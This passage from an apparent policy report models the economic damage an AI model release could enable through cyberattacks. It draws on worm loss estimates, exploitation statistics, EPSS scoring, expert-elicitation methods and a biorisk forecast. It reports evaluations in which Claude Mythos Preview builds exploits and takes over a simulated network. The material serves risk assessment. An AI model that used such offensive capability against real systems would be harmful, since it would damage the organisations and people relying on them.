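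The $9.1 billion could be too high, because rivals may have picked up some of the lost sales and some sales were only delayed. It could also be too low, because it leaves out governments and every company in Ukraine, where three-quarters of the infections occurred. Adjusting for those omissions gives roughly $17 billion. Halstead and Righetti also made another estimate, based on a claim by Ukraine's finance minister that the worm cost 0.5% of the country's GDP. They divided that loss by the number of Ukrainian infections and scaled the cost per infection to incomes in other countries, which gave $2.6 billion. They trust this figure less because nobody can verify the minister's claim.

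The estimate for WannaCry is even less reliable. Researchers had estimated that the worm cost English hospitals about £6 million. Halstead and Righetti scaled this up to the whole health service and then to the world, reaching about $1 billion using assumptions they call highly subjective. For an upper bound, they assumed that each of WannaCry's 230,000 infections cost as much as a NotPetya infection, about $17,000, which gives $4 billion. If the losses were the same share of the world economy as of the health service's budget, the total would be between $4.4 billion and $68 billion, depending on which estimate of the health service's losses one uses.

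### The older worm figures

Estimates of the damage from several early-2000s worms are far higher. Johansmeyer's dataset lists $65 billion for SoBig and $67 billion for MyDoom. Halstead and Righetti would not be surprised if the figures from before 2005 were at least ten times too high.

Many of these estimates trace back to Mi2g, a security firm that used a secret model and stood to gain from publicity. By Mi2g's figures, damage from major attacks grew 46-fold between 1999 and 2003, while a survey of American organizations found growth of 1.6 times. Applying the survey's growth rate to Mi2g's 1999 figure gives $4 billion for 2003, not Mi2g's $120 billion. At a single congressional hearing in 2003, witnesses and documents gave costs for SoBig ranging from $500 million to $30 billion. Where sources disagreed, Johansmeyer took the highest figure. This suited his purpose, which was to show that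 cyber catastrophes are smaller than people fear even by generous estimates, but anyone who uses his dataset to estimate expected damage will be starting from exaggerated losses.

This affects the tail estimates too. Henderson and colleagues check their forecast against Johansmeyer's record, in which 82% of all losses date from 1998 to 2004. If those losses are ten times too large, the record contains far fewer events of the size they forecast and provides little support for their forecast.

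### How much worse the worms could have been

WannaCry's code contained a kill switch that stopped the worm from encrypting a computer's files if a certain web address existed. A researcher registered that address about seven hours into the attack. NotPetya's makers aimed it at Ukraine. Both worms also used flaws that Microsoft had patched in March 2017, about two months before WannaCry and more than three months before NotPetya, which meant many computers were already protected against them.

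Halstead and Righetti estimated the cost of worse versions in several ways. WannaCry infections had been doubling about every 1.2 hours. If that had continued for eight more hours, the worm would have reached 24 million machines and, at the same cost per machine, done $210 billion of damage. After 13 more hours it would have run out of vulnerable computers, at $3.9 trillion. For NotPetya, losing 0.5% of GDP everywhere, as Ukraine reportedly did, would have cost $408 billion. A third method counts only replacement computers. A Ukrainian official said the worm had destroyed 5% of the country's machines, and 5% of the world's 2 billion computers at $500 each comes to $50 billion. (The report prints $25 billion, which doesn't match its own inputs.)

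The trillion-dollar figures are not credible, and Halstead and Righetti don't believe them. Growth slows as a worm runs out of new targets and defenders unplug machines. Damage also grows more slowly than infections, since a company that has shut down because 10% of its computers are infected loses much less when the worm reaches the other 90%. Worm scenarios from the insurance market Lloyd's imply a cost of about $2,600 per infected machine, which would cut the $210 billion figure to about $62 billion.

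They estimate damage on the order of $100 billion for the worst versions in 2017. For a worm released today, they use $150 billion as a rough upper bound because Windows and security software have improved. A heavy-tailed average requires a cap like this, but this one rests on judgment and applies only to worms that damage data. An attack of another kind, such as one that disabled power grids, could have a different cap.

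### Whether past losses predict AI-assisted ones

A severity distribution fitted to past losses reflects who attacked whom in the past. If a model changes who attacks whom, L changes even if the loss from each type of attack stays the same.

CSIS expects the heaviest losses from AI-assisted attacks to fall on small and foreign firms, because large American companies have better security and got the strongest defensive models first. Suppose, with invented figures, that criminals carry out 90 successful attacks on small firms at an average loss of $200,000 each and 10 on large firms at $10 million each, for a total of $118 million. If a new model doubles the attacks on small firms and those on large firms don't change, the number of attacks rises by 90% but the damage by only 15%. Multiplying the new number of attacks by the old average loss would give an increase about six times too large.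 The harm to the victims may still be severe, since in Verizon's data the worst 2.5% of losses at small firms exceed 7% of annual revenue, compared with less than 2% at larger ones.

Attackers can also change targets quickly without any new technology. In Resilience's *2025 Cyber Risk Report*, retailers went from almost no material losses in 2024 to one of the three costliest sectors, with an average loss of $2.6 million. The insurer attributes this to criminals discovering how well extortion works on retailers, rather than to a sudden weakening of retailers' systems. An estimator could not have predicted the change from 2024 losses alone.

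The attacker's motive may matter more than the choice of victim. Ransomware gangs want payment, and Verizon's earlier research found that their opening demand is typically about 1.3% of the victim's revenue. They gain nothing from destroying computers when they can't collect a ransom from the owners. Russia released the most destructive worm of recent years, and aimed it mainly at one country. Halstead and Righetti point out that AI could give similar abilities to lone attackers or terrorists who want to cause the widest possible damage, and could help them avoid mistakes like WannaCry's kill switch.

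Claims data contain almost nothing about attackers like these, so an estimator has to add their expected damage separately, by multiplying a yearly probability by a loss. If a release raised the yearly chance of a $100 billion worm by one percentage point, expected annual damage would rise by $1 billion, even if the losses insurers see in an ordinary year stayed the same.

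## From discovered software flaws to damage

By November 2, 2026, Claude models had reported 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software, according to Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026). Nobody can convert that count directly into a dollar estimate of damage. Losses fall if the software's maintainers get the list first and repair the flaws, and rise only if criminals find the same flaws first, can build exploits, choose to use them, and can reach machines that still have the flaws.

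An estimate of the damage therefore multiplies five quantities:

Added damage = F × e × u × S × l

F is the number of extra flaws that attackers learn about because of the release, e is the share of those flaws that someone turns into a working exploit, and u is the share of those exploits that attackers use. S is the number of systems that each used exploit compromises, which depends on how many are still unpatched, and l is the average loss per compromised system. Public data rarely separate e from u, or S from l, so in practice an estimator works with the share of flaws that attackers exploit (e × u) and the loss per exploited flaw (S × l).

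### How many flaws there are

Most published software flaws receive a number in the CVE list, a public register. The list grew by 25,068 flaws in 2022 and by more than 40,000 in 2025. It grew 45% faster in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, according to *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* from the security data company VulnCheck (Garrity, 2026). Garrity's figures imply about 35,000 new entries in that half-year. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report*, which uses the company's own collection, lists 21,667 disclosures for the same period and growth of only 8%.

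These counts rise when more people look for flaws or register them, even if software gets no worse. They also omit some flaws. On October 5, at least 1,983 flaws had a public advisory but no entry in the list, according to Empirical Security, a company that forecasts which flaws attackers will use.

Counts of the flaws a model has found should be discounted further. Outside security firms have reviewed 6,376 of Claude's 37,966 candidate flaws and confirmed 94% of those reviewed, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the confirmed findings include duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. Claude's severity ratings also need discounting. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle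 In*).

### How many of them attackers use

The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities, which federal agencies use to decide what to patch first. The catalog gives a minimum count of exploited flaws. CISA added 245 in 2025, while VulnCheck (2026) found 884 newly exploited ones. For the first half of 2026, Flashpoint counted 239 exploited flaws and reported that CISA had added 82. VulnCheck counted 495. Recorded Future counted 215, according to ThreatCluster's *Surge in Exploited CVEs and Malware Activity in H1 2026* (2026).

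Sensors detect attempts to use many more flaws than CISA's catalog lists. Security companies run intrusion detectors and decoy machines around the world that log attempts to use known flaws. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) pooled data from several of these networks and found that CISA's catalog contained only 5.9% of the flaws that attackers tried in December 2022. But the sensors also log attempts that fail, attempts on machines that don't have the flaw, and some scans by researchers. They mostly monitor internet-facing equipment, so they are poor at detecting attacks on factory systems or medical devices.

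The published shares depend mainly on which of these definitions the analyst chose. The table also draws on Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*, which reports monthly sensor data, and BriefGlance's *VulnCheck Report* (2026).

| Measure | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws published by the end of 2022 that sensors saw attackers try between July 2016 and December 2022 | 6.4% | Jacobs and colleagues |
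| Published flaws that sensors see attackers try in a typical month | about 5% | Empirical Security |
| Flaws published in 2025 with confirmed use by early 2026 | about 1% | BriefGlance |
| Newly exploited flaws of any age, divided by newly published flaws, first half of 2026 | 1.4% | Garrity |
| Flaws found with AI's help that have confirmed use | 1.3% | Garrity |

The confirmed shares will grow, because evidence of an attack can surface years after a flaw's publication. The 1.4% also falls immediately when publication jumps by 45%, even if each flaw's eventual chance of exploitation hasn't changed. The figure for AI-found flaws rests on 14 cases out of 1,061, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%.

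### The Exploit Prediction Scoring System

An estimator who has a list of specific flaws can estimate each one's chance of being exploited, which is better than applying an average share to all of them. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a free public service, scores every flaw in the CVE list daily. The score is the estimated probability that sensors will record at least one attempt to exploit the flaw in the next 30 days.

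Jacobs and colleagues describe the third version, which used 1,477 inputs for each flaw, including its age, its vendor, keywords from its description, mentions on Twitter, and whether anyone had published exploit code. The model is a series of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the trees before it. The researchers trained it on data up to October 2022 and compared its scores on December 1 with the exploitation attempts sensors recorded over the next 30 days.

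A firm that patched every flaw with an EPSS score of 0.36 or more would have patched 3.5% of all published flaws. Attackers tried 78.5% of those flaws that month, and the firm would have covered 67.8% of all the flaws attackers tried. The usual alternative is to patch every flaw with a severity rating of 7 or more out of 10. That rule covered 82% of the flaws attackers tried, but it required patching 58% of all published flaws. Choosing flaws by EPSS score reached the same coverage by patching 7.3% of them.

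The scores also work as probabilities. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, was 0.0162. Attackers tried about 4% of all flaws that month, so giving every flaw a 4% chance would have scored about 0.040. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports a further gain in June 2026, from 0.514 to 0.633 on a ranking measure where random guessing gets about 0.025 and a perfect model gets 1. Empirical Security builds the model and ran this test itself.

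A damage estimate can use EPSS by adding up the scores. If 5,000 flaws have an average score of 0.02, sensors should detect attempts to exploit about 100 of them in the next month. Multiplying by 12 would overstate the number of flaws attacked in a year, because attackers return to the same flaws month after month.

Converting the total into a loss takes several more steps. CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, points out that a score refers to an attempt on some system somewhere, not on a particular organization's systems. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) notes that EPSS also leaves out the impact of an attack and any local defenses. EPSS can't score unpublished flaws, which a powerful model might find for attackers. Its training data also come from attackers who mostly built exploits without such a model, so its probabilities could be too low after a release until new attack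 data arrive.

### How long systems stay exposed

Estimates of the time from a flaw's publication to its exploitation range from minus one week to almost three months. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), from Google's incident response unit Mandiant, reports a mean of minus seven days for 2025, which means that attackers typically struck before a patch existed. Rapid7 (2026) found a median of 5.0 days between publication and listing in CISA's catalog, down from 8.5 a year earlier. VulnCheck's median was 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 in 2025.

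The figures differ because they cover different flaws. VulnCheck includes old flaws that attackers have only now begun to exploit, and 30% of its 2026 cases were more than a year old. All three figures leave out flaws that nobody exploits.

VulnCheck's median fell mainly because cases more than a year old dropped from 36% of the total to 30% (*State of Exploitation 1H 2026*, 2026). Attackers had exploited 38% of the 2025 cases within a month of publication and 39% of the 2026 cases, so the detailed counts don't support the conclusion that attackers are speeding up.

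Patching is slow by comparison. Research by Kenna Security and Cyentia, which Jacobs and colleagues cite, followed hundreds of companies and found that the median company fixed 15.5% of its open flaws in a month. A quarter of companies fixed less than 6.6%. If a company fixes a share r each month, chosen at random, the share still open after t months is:

Share unpatched = (1 − r)^t

After 80 days, the median company would still have 64% of its flaws open, and a company fixing 6.6% a month would have 84%. Real exposure to the flaws attackers use is probably lower, since companies try to patch dangerous flaws first, but they often patch them too late. VPNCentral's *One billion KEV records show patching teams are working harder* reports data from the security company Qualys on 52 flaws for which attackers had working exploits. Organizations patched 88% of these flaws more slowly than attackers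 exploited them, and for about half, attackers had a working exploit before a patch existed.

### A worked example

Suppose a release gives attackers 5,000 extra flaws. If they exploit 1% of them and each exploited flaw causes $10 million in losses, the damage is:

5,000 × 1% × $10 million = $0.5 billion

If they exploit 5% and each causes $100 million, the damage is:

5,000 × 5% × $100 million = $25 billion

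The shares come from the measurements above, but nobody measures the loss per exploited flaw, so it can only be estimated roughly. GovAI estimated that cybercrime costs businesses and the public sector about $200 billion a year, and Kutscher reports that attackers got in through exploits in 32% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated. If the same share holds for losses, exploits account for $64 billion a year. That is $72 million for each of VulnCheck's 884 newly exploited flaws, or $5 million for each of the roughly 12,000 flaws that sensors detect attackers trying each month. The assumed range of $10 million to $100 million is therefore plausible, though it could be somewhat high.

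Whichever average is right, an additional flaw probably adds less damage than that average. A gang that can run only 50 intrusions a year will still run 50 if it gets a better exploit, and it may stop using an older one. Its success rate might improve, or it might reach richer victims, but the new exploit would largely replace losses that the old one was already causing. Multiplying the number of extra flaws by the average loss assumes that attackers have spare capacity to exploit them.

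Both factors must also use the same definition of exploitation. Combining the 5% share, which counts any attempt, with the $72 million, which applies only to confirmed new cases, would overstate the damage.

### If exploits become cheap

Attackers may have ignored more than nine flaws in ten because most flaws are worthless to them. The software may have few users, or exploiting the flaw may require access that already amounts to a break-in. Attackers may also have ignored many useful flaws because building an exploit took weeks of skilled work. A capable model would remove the need for that work, but it would not make the worthless flaws useful.

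Evidence from 2025 and the first half of 2026 suggests that exploit code wasn't what attackers mainly lacked. Flashpoint found public or working exploit code for 19% of the flaws it collected in the first half of 2026, while the number of flaws it saw attackers using equaled about 1.1% of that collection. Some of the code is useless, however. VulnCheck (2026) tracked exploits for 10,480 of the flaws published in 2025 and attributes much of the growth in exploits to AI-generated code, including code that doesn't work. It also found that about a third of the flaws used in ransomware attacks in 2025 still had no public or commercial exploit the following January, so gangs got exploits privately when a flaw was valuable enough.

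Even a large rise in the share of flaws that criminals exploit may add little damage. Suppose that, out of 100 flaws, one would earn criminals $5 million, four would earn $200,000 each and the rest almost nothing. If an exploit costs $500,000 to build and use, criminals attack only the first flaw. If the cost falls to $10,000, they attack five. The share exploited rises fivefold, but their takings rise by only 16%, from $5 million to $5.8 million.

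This example leaves out how cheap exploits affect the most valuable flaw. More gangs can use that flaw, and they can start sooner, while more systems remain unpatched. S may therefore rise by more than the share of flaws exploited does. If a model also carries out the rest of the intrusion, it removes the limit on how many attacks a gang can run, and past averages are then of little use for estimating damage.

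Data up to June 2026 show no surge in exploited flaws. Garrity found that about 200 flaws were confirmed as exploited within 31 days of publication, almost the same number as in 2024 and 2025, though Recorded Future's count rose by 34% over a year. Google's count of flaws that attackers exploited before a patch existed was 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025 (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026, *Look What You Made Us Patch*). Exploiting a flaw before a patch exists takes the most skill, so a model that replaces skill should eventually raise Google's count. But few criminals had a Mythos-class model before July, and reports of AI-assisted attacks rose sharply in the autumn.

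### What Mythos changed

A release estimate depends on whether a model raises F, by finding more flaws, or e, by turning more of them into exploits. Claude Mythos Preview clearly raised e, but its effect on F is harder to establish.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. Most of the benchmarks test exploit building. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some early comparisons found the two models equal, partly because testers used a weaker, early version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored near the maximum on the older benchmarks.

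Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether the model could carry out a whole attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could do before April 2025. It also attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. The model took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The simulated network had no defenders watching it, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI can't say whether it would succeed against a well-defended company.

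Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 bugs that Mythos Preview had found, 180 of them rated high severity. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Across 21 organizations that Epoch AI examined, the number of serious flaws in May was 262% above the 2025 average.

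But these organizations were also searching much harder. Anthropic had pledged usage credits to its Glasswing partners, and Mozilla had built a system that ran many searches in parallel and tested each suspected bug. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The best evidence comes from curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw in curl, and its four other reports turned out not to be vulnerabilities. In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier goes further and denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Epoch AI's narrower conclusion fits the evidence better, because Mythos Preview raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better than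 earlier models, which saves human reviewers time.

A high-severity bug is also not yet a working attack. Mozilla rates bugs largely by how the program crashes and generally doesn't build exploits to check whether attackers could use them. An attacker usually has to combine several bugs to get through Firefox's layers of protection. Counting all 180 high-severity bugs as separate ways into users' computers would therefore overestimate the damage.

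For marginal damage, F should include only the flaws that attackers couldn't have found with models they already had. If an attacker with an older model and the same budget would have found 4,000 of the 5,000 flaws in the worked example, F is 1,000 and the range falls to between $0.1 billion and $5 billion. The 4,000 still add to marginal damage if the new model can build exploits for them and the older one can't.

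### The Shadow Brokers leak

The closest historical case to an open release of hacking ability is a leak on April 14, 2017, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a set of exploits from the US National Security Agency. Anyone could download them, and the leak was irreversible. WannaCry used one of the exploits to spread four weeks later, on May 12, and NotPetya followed on June 27.

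Microsoft's March patch gave defenders a month's head start on the leak. But WannaCry struck about two months after the patch, and at the median company's patching rate, 71% of flaws are still open by then.

A few leaked exploits made the two worms possible. Together the worms cost roughly $11 billion by Halstead and Righetti's central figures, far more than the worked example's upper figure of $100 million per exploited flaw. The average loss per exploited flaw has to include rare events of this size. If one exploited flaw in 500 led to a $10 billion worm, worms alone would add $20 million to that average.

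The case doesn't show what ordinary criminals would do with such tools. The US government blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya, and both states had hackers who might have built something similar later. NotPetya could also spread without the leaked exploits, so some of its damage would have happened without the leak. People remember this leak because it went so badly, so it is a poor guide to the average leak.

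A model release differs from the Shadow Brokers leak in ways that could make it more or less damaging. The Shadow Brokers published ready-to-use exploits for a fixed set of flaws, most of which had patches. A model can keep producing exploits for new flaws, including unpatched ones, but it also helps defenders find and repair those flaws.

### What defenders gain

Suppose the release would add $5 billion of damage, from 5,000 flaws, 2% exploited and $50 million each. Suppose also that defenders find half of those flaws first, that maintainers patch 60% of what defenders find before attackers get to it, and that 80% of systems install the patches in time. Defenders then avoid:

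$5 billion × 50% × 60% × 80% = $1.2 billion

The middle factor is currently much lower for open-source software. By November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, who had patched 629, or 12%. Using 12% instead of 60% reduces the saving to about $0.25 billion. Some of the reports were recent, and some may be false alarms, so the final share should be higher. But Anthropic reported in May that several maintainers, many of them volunteers, had asked it to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Mozilla needed more than 100 people to write and review its fixes.

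Defenders also remove flaws that attackers would have found without the new model. This can change the estimate more than any other factor because existing losses are so large. If the repairs cut the $64 billion a year lost to exploits by 5%, defenders save another $3.2 billion. Together with the $1.2 billion, that reduces the marginal damage from $5 billion to $0.6 billion. If the repairs cut existing losses by 10%, the marginal damage becomes negative, at −$2.6 billion.

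Publishing a patch also shows attackers where the flaw was, and a model that builds exploits quickly lets them use that information before everyone has updated. Releasing many patches at once can therefore raise losses for organizations that are slow to install them, even while it protects everyone else.

Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026), economists at the Bank for International Settlements, argue in *A Mythos moment?* that attackers may have the advantage, because a defender has to protect every system all the time, whereas an attacker needs only one way in. If a tool cuts the cost of finding that way in, attackers can gain even when both sides adopt it equally fast. The economists estimate that a full attack costs $5,000 to $10,000 in computing with Mythos Preview and $50 to $100 with the cheapest models.

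The argument is strongest for a bank or hospital with hundreds of old systems from different suppliers. It is weaker for a program like Firefox, where one patch protects every user who updates and forces an attacker who relied on that flaw to find another. How much defenders gain from a release depends on how much of the world's software can be patched this way.

Aldasoro and colleagues also expect firms to search too little for flaws on their own. A bank that finds a flaw in widely shared software pays the whole cost of the search, while most of the benefit goes to other users. They recommend coordinated scanning and giving defenders access to frontier models before attackers get them.

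## Asking experts for numbers, and how well it works

Nobody has loss data for a model that isn't out yet. An estimator can borrow figures from the past but has to adjust them, for example by guessing how many gangs a release would create. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that data are scarce even on the harm from AI systems already in use. Expert elicitation still relies on guesses, but they come from several people who know different things and have to state how unsure they are, and the guesses are recorded so that others can check them.

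Experts should be asked questions that events can settle, and "How dangerous is this model?" is too vague for that. A usable pair of questions would be how much businesses will lose to ransomware over the next 12 months if the developer publishes the weights on March 1, and how much they will lose if it doesn't. The difference between the answers is one part of the marginal damage. Nobody can ever check that difference directly, because only one of the two futures will happen. The evidence on how well expert elicitation works therefore comes mostly from other subjects, such as coral reefs and contaminated beef.

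### Delphi and IDEA

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method, the oldest of the standard procedures. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes it as a series of questionnaires with feedback in between. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) uses four rounds. Experts answer alone, and the organizer then shows them the range that holds the middle half of the answers, without saying who gave them. Anyone whose answer falls outside that range can defend it or change it. After the last round, the organizer reports a statistic such as the median.

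Anonymity keeps the most senior person from swaying the others. But Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, found that answers usually draw closer together from round to round, which doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. People may move toward the middle because defending an unusual answer takes effort. That could make a damage estimate too low, because the one expert with a very high number may be the only one who has considered computer worms.

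Delphi seems to help on average. *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), a review of experiments, found that Delphi groups beat a simple statistical combination of separate answers in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. Against ordinary discussion groups, they won in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. The review found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured procedures.

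The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a modified Delphi that keeps the private answers but lets the experts argue in between. Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA (Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate)*, give the four questions that each expert answers about a quantity:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
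3. What is your best estimate?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between the lowest and the highest?

Each expert reviews the evidence and answers alone. The experts then see one another's answers, discuss why they differ, and answer again in private. An analyst combines the second set of answers. Jiang and colleagues allow two weeks to four months for preparation and two to six weeks for the elicitation, so a developer would have to start well before the release date.

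Because experts choose their own confidence level, the analyst has to convert their ranges to a common one, often 80%. The usual method stretches the distances from the best estimate in proportion. For an expert who gives $2 billion, $5 billion and $20 billion with 60% confidence, in billions:

Low = 5 − (5 − 2) × 80/60 = 1

High = 5 + (20 − 5) × 80/60 = 25

If the expert's low value had been $1 billion, the same rule would have produced a negative loss. Stretching the range on a logarithmic scale avoids this.

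Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the protocol on 14 questions about the Great Barrier Reef, such as starfish density and water temperature, before anyone knew the answers. They randomly assigned 76 people to eight groups. In the first round, the typical individual had an error score of 0.042 and the typical group 0.032, where zero is perfect. The gain after discussion was smaller. Among the 58 people who stayed for the second round, the typical group's error fell from 0.031 to 0.027, and its 80% ranges contained the truth 77% of the time, up from 69%. No comparison group answered twice without discussion, so some of that gain may come from answering a second time.

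Neither years of experience nor self-rated knowledge predicted accuracy in this study, and the most accurate participants were not people their peers had recommended. A developer that picks a panel by reputation may therefore gain little accuracy.

### Weighting experts by test questions

A test might identify good forecasters even if credentials don't. In the classical model, which Roger Cooke developed, experts first answer a set of test questions whose answers the analyst knows but they don't. For each question, they give a low value that they think has a 5% chance of being above the true value, a middle value, and a high value that they think has a 95% chance of being above it. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) explains how the answers are scored.

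With 20 test questions, a well-calibrated expert should find about one true value below the low figure, nine between the low and the middle, nine between the middle and the high, and one above the high. The analyst measures the departure from that pattern:

T = 2N × Σ s × ln(s / p)

N is the number of questions, s is the share of true values that fell in each band, and p is the share that should have. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance, calculated from a chi-squared distribution. An expert whose counts are 2, 8, 8 and 2 scores about 0.62, while one whose counts are 4, 6, 6 and 4 scores about 0.006.

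Each expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by an information score, which rewards narrow ranges, so experts can't earn a high weight by always giving very wide ranges. If these two experts gave equally narrow ranges, the first would get about 100 times the weight of the second because of four answers out of 20. The model also drops experts below a cut-off.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, tested the approach on 49 studies with 530 experts. They set the weights using about 80% of each study's test questions and scored the results on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. This answers one complaint in *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), that earlier comparisons scored the method on the same questions used to set the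 weights.

It doesn't address the other criticism in that paper, that success is measured by calibration times information, the same product that determines the weights. On the held-out questions, performance weighting had a lower average calibration score than equal weights (0.43 compared with 0.54), but scored higher overall because its ranges were narrower. For a release decision, in which rare large losses may account for most of the expected damage, a narrower and slightly less reliable range isn't obviously an improvement.

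Distance from the truth is a fairer test of performance weighting, since the weights aren't directly based on it. Cooke and colleagues found that averaging the experts' medians typically gave errors 1.65 times as large as performance weighting did, and 1.46 times as large as combining their full distributions with equal weights. Weighting by itself therefore cut the typical error by about 12% (1.65 / 1.46 ≈ 1.13), and most of the gain over averaging medians came from using full distributions.

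Some experts seem to be better than others. When Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled the answers within each panel, the resulting artificial experts differed from one another far less than the real ones had. Researchers disagree about whether a short test can identify the better experts. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites the critics Bolger and Rowe, who argue that 10 questions are too few and that detecting a calibration difference of 0.1 would take 1,546 judgments.

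Related questions weaken the test further. Suppose a panel on AI and cybercrime answers 20 questions about losses in 2026, and ransomware gangs have an unusually quiet year. Many of the true values would fall below the experts' low figures, and a sensible expert would score badly because of one surprise. In Calleo's simulations, the usual scoring rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts, when it should have rejected 5%. In three real studies, 18 to 21 test questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 unrelated ones.

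For AI releases, it is also unclear what to test experts on. Someone who can guess last quarter's count of exploited flaws may not be good at judging how a new kind of model would change it. Averaging the experts' full probability distributions with equal weights seems the safer default, since it captures most of the measured gain without any test questions.

### Combining the answers

Suppose five experts estimate the expected annual damage from a release at $1 billion, $2 billion, $5 billion, $10 billion and $200 billion. The table shows three ways to combine these estimates, and what happens if the last expert says $2 trillion instead.

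| Rule | Highest answer $200 billion | Highest answer $2 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Median | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Geometric mean | $7 billion | $11 billion |
| Arithmetic mean | $44 billion | $404 billion |

With the same expert answers, a developer that holds back any model with expected damage above $20 billion would release this one under the first two rules and hold it back under the third.

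The arithmetic mean is right if each number is an expected value and the decision-maker thinks each expert is equally likely to understand the situation correctly. A 20% chance that the expert who estimated $200 billion is right adds $40 billion to the expected damage, whatever the other four estimate. But the result is very sensitive to that 20%. If the highest expert deserves a weight of only 5% and the others share the rest equally, the mean falls to about $14 billion.

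The geometric mean of experts' estimates makes sense if everyone is estimating the same fixed amount and is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. It then estimates the median, which for heavy-tailed losses is well below the average. It also fails if anyone answers zero or a negative number, and marginal damage can be either.

The median works well when some answers may come from a misunderstanding, such as counting total losses instead of added losses. In the reef study, the largest improvements in the second round usually came from people who had misread the question. But if the expert who estimated $200 billion understood the question and has an argument for that figure, using the median discards that argument.

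All three rules use one number from each expert, and it isn't always clear which statistic that number is. If the expert who answered $5 billion was giving the median of a lognormal distribution with a 90% range from $0.5 billion to $50 billion, that expert's expected damage is about $13 billion. Averaging several such medians doesn't give an expected value.

Averaging the endpoints of experts' ranges creates a different problem. Cooke and colleagues give the example of two experts whose 90% ranges are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging the endpoints gives 5 to 6, a range that looks very confident but that neither expert believes. Averaging the distributions keeps both experts' ranges, so the result spans 0 to 11. In a real case, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true figure was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533,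 while the median of their combined distribution was close to 200.

Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, found that the errors in experts' single-number forecasts have such heavy tails that averages may never settle down, and enlarging the panel can make them worse. A larger and more varied panel did help when experts gave full probability distributions. A damage estimate should therefore collect distributions and average them. The arithmetic mean of the combined distribution is the expected damage, and it's worth publishing the individual answers alongside it so readers can see whether one person accounts for most of the total.

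### A forecast of AI-enabled epidemics

Expert panels in cybersecurity mostly supply inputs to larger models, but in biology a panel has forecast the harm itself. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2025, drew on 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. They estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then gave new estimates assuming that AI had reached various capabilities by early 2026.

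| Condition | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesize influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on DNA orders | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row are closed weights, protection against jailbreaks, and laws that require companies selling synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. Together they cut the increase by nearly nine-tenths, from 0.95 percentage points to 0.1. An open-weight release removes the first two safeguards and leaves only the screening.

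The experts' answers aren't entirely consistent. Enabling half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus is surely a bigger step than doing well on a test, but the median expert assigned it a lower risk. People find it hard to tell a 1.25% chance from a 1.5% one, and a damage estimate multiplies such differences by very large losses.

A conditional forecast also differs from an estimate of uplift. A world in which AI beats virologists on a test probably has better AI in general, and the experts' 1.5% may include the effects of all of it. The increase can't be attributed to any one release either. The institute and the nonprofit SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched the top virologists by April 2025, so a later model with the same score would add much less.

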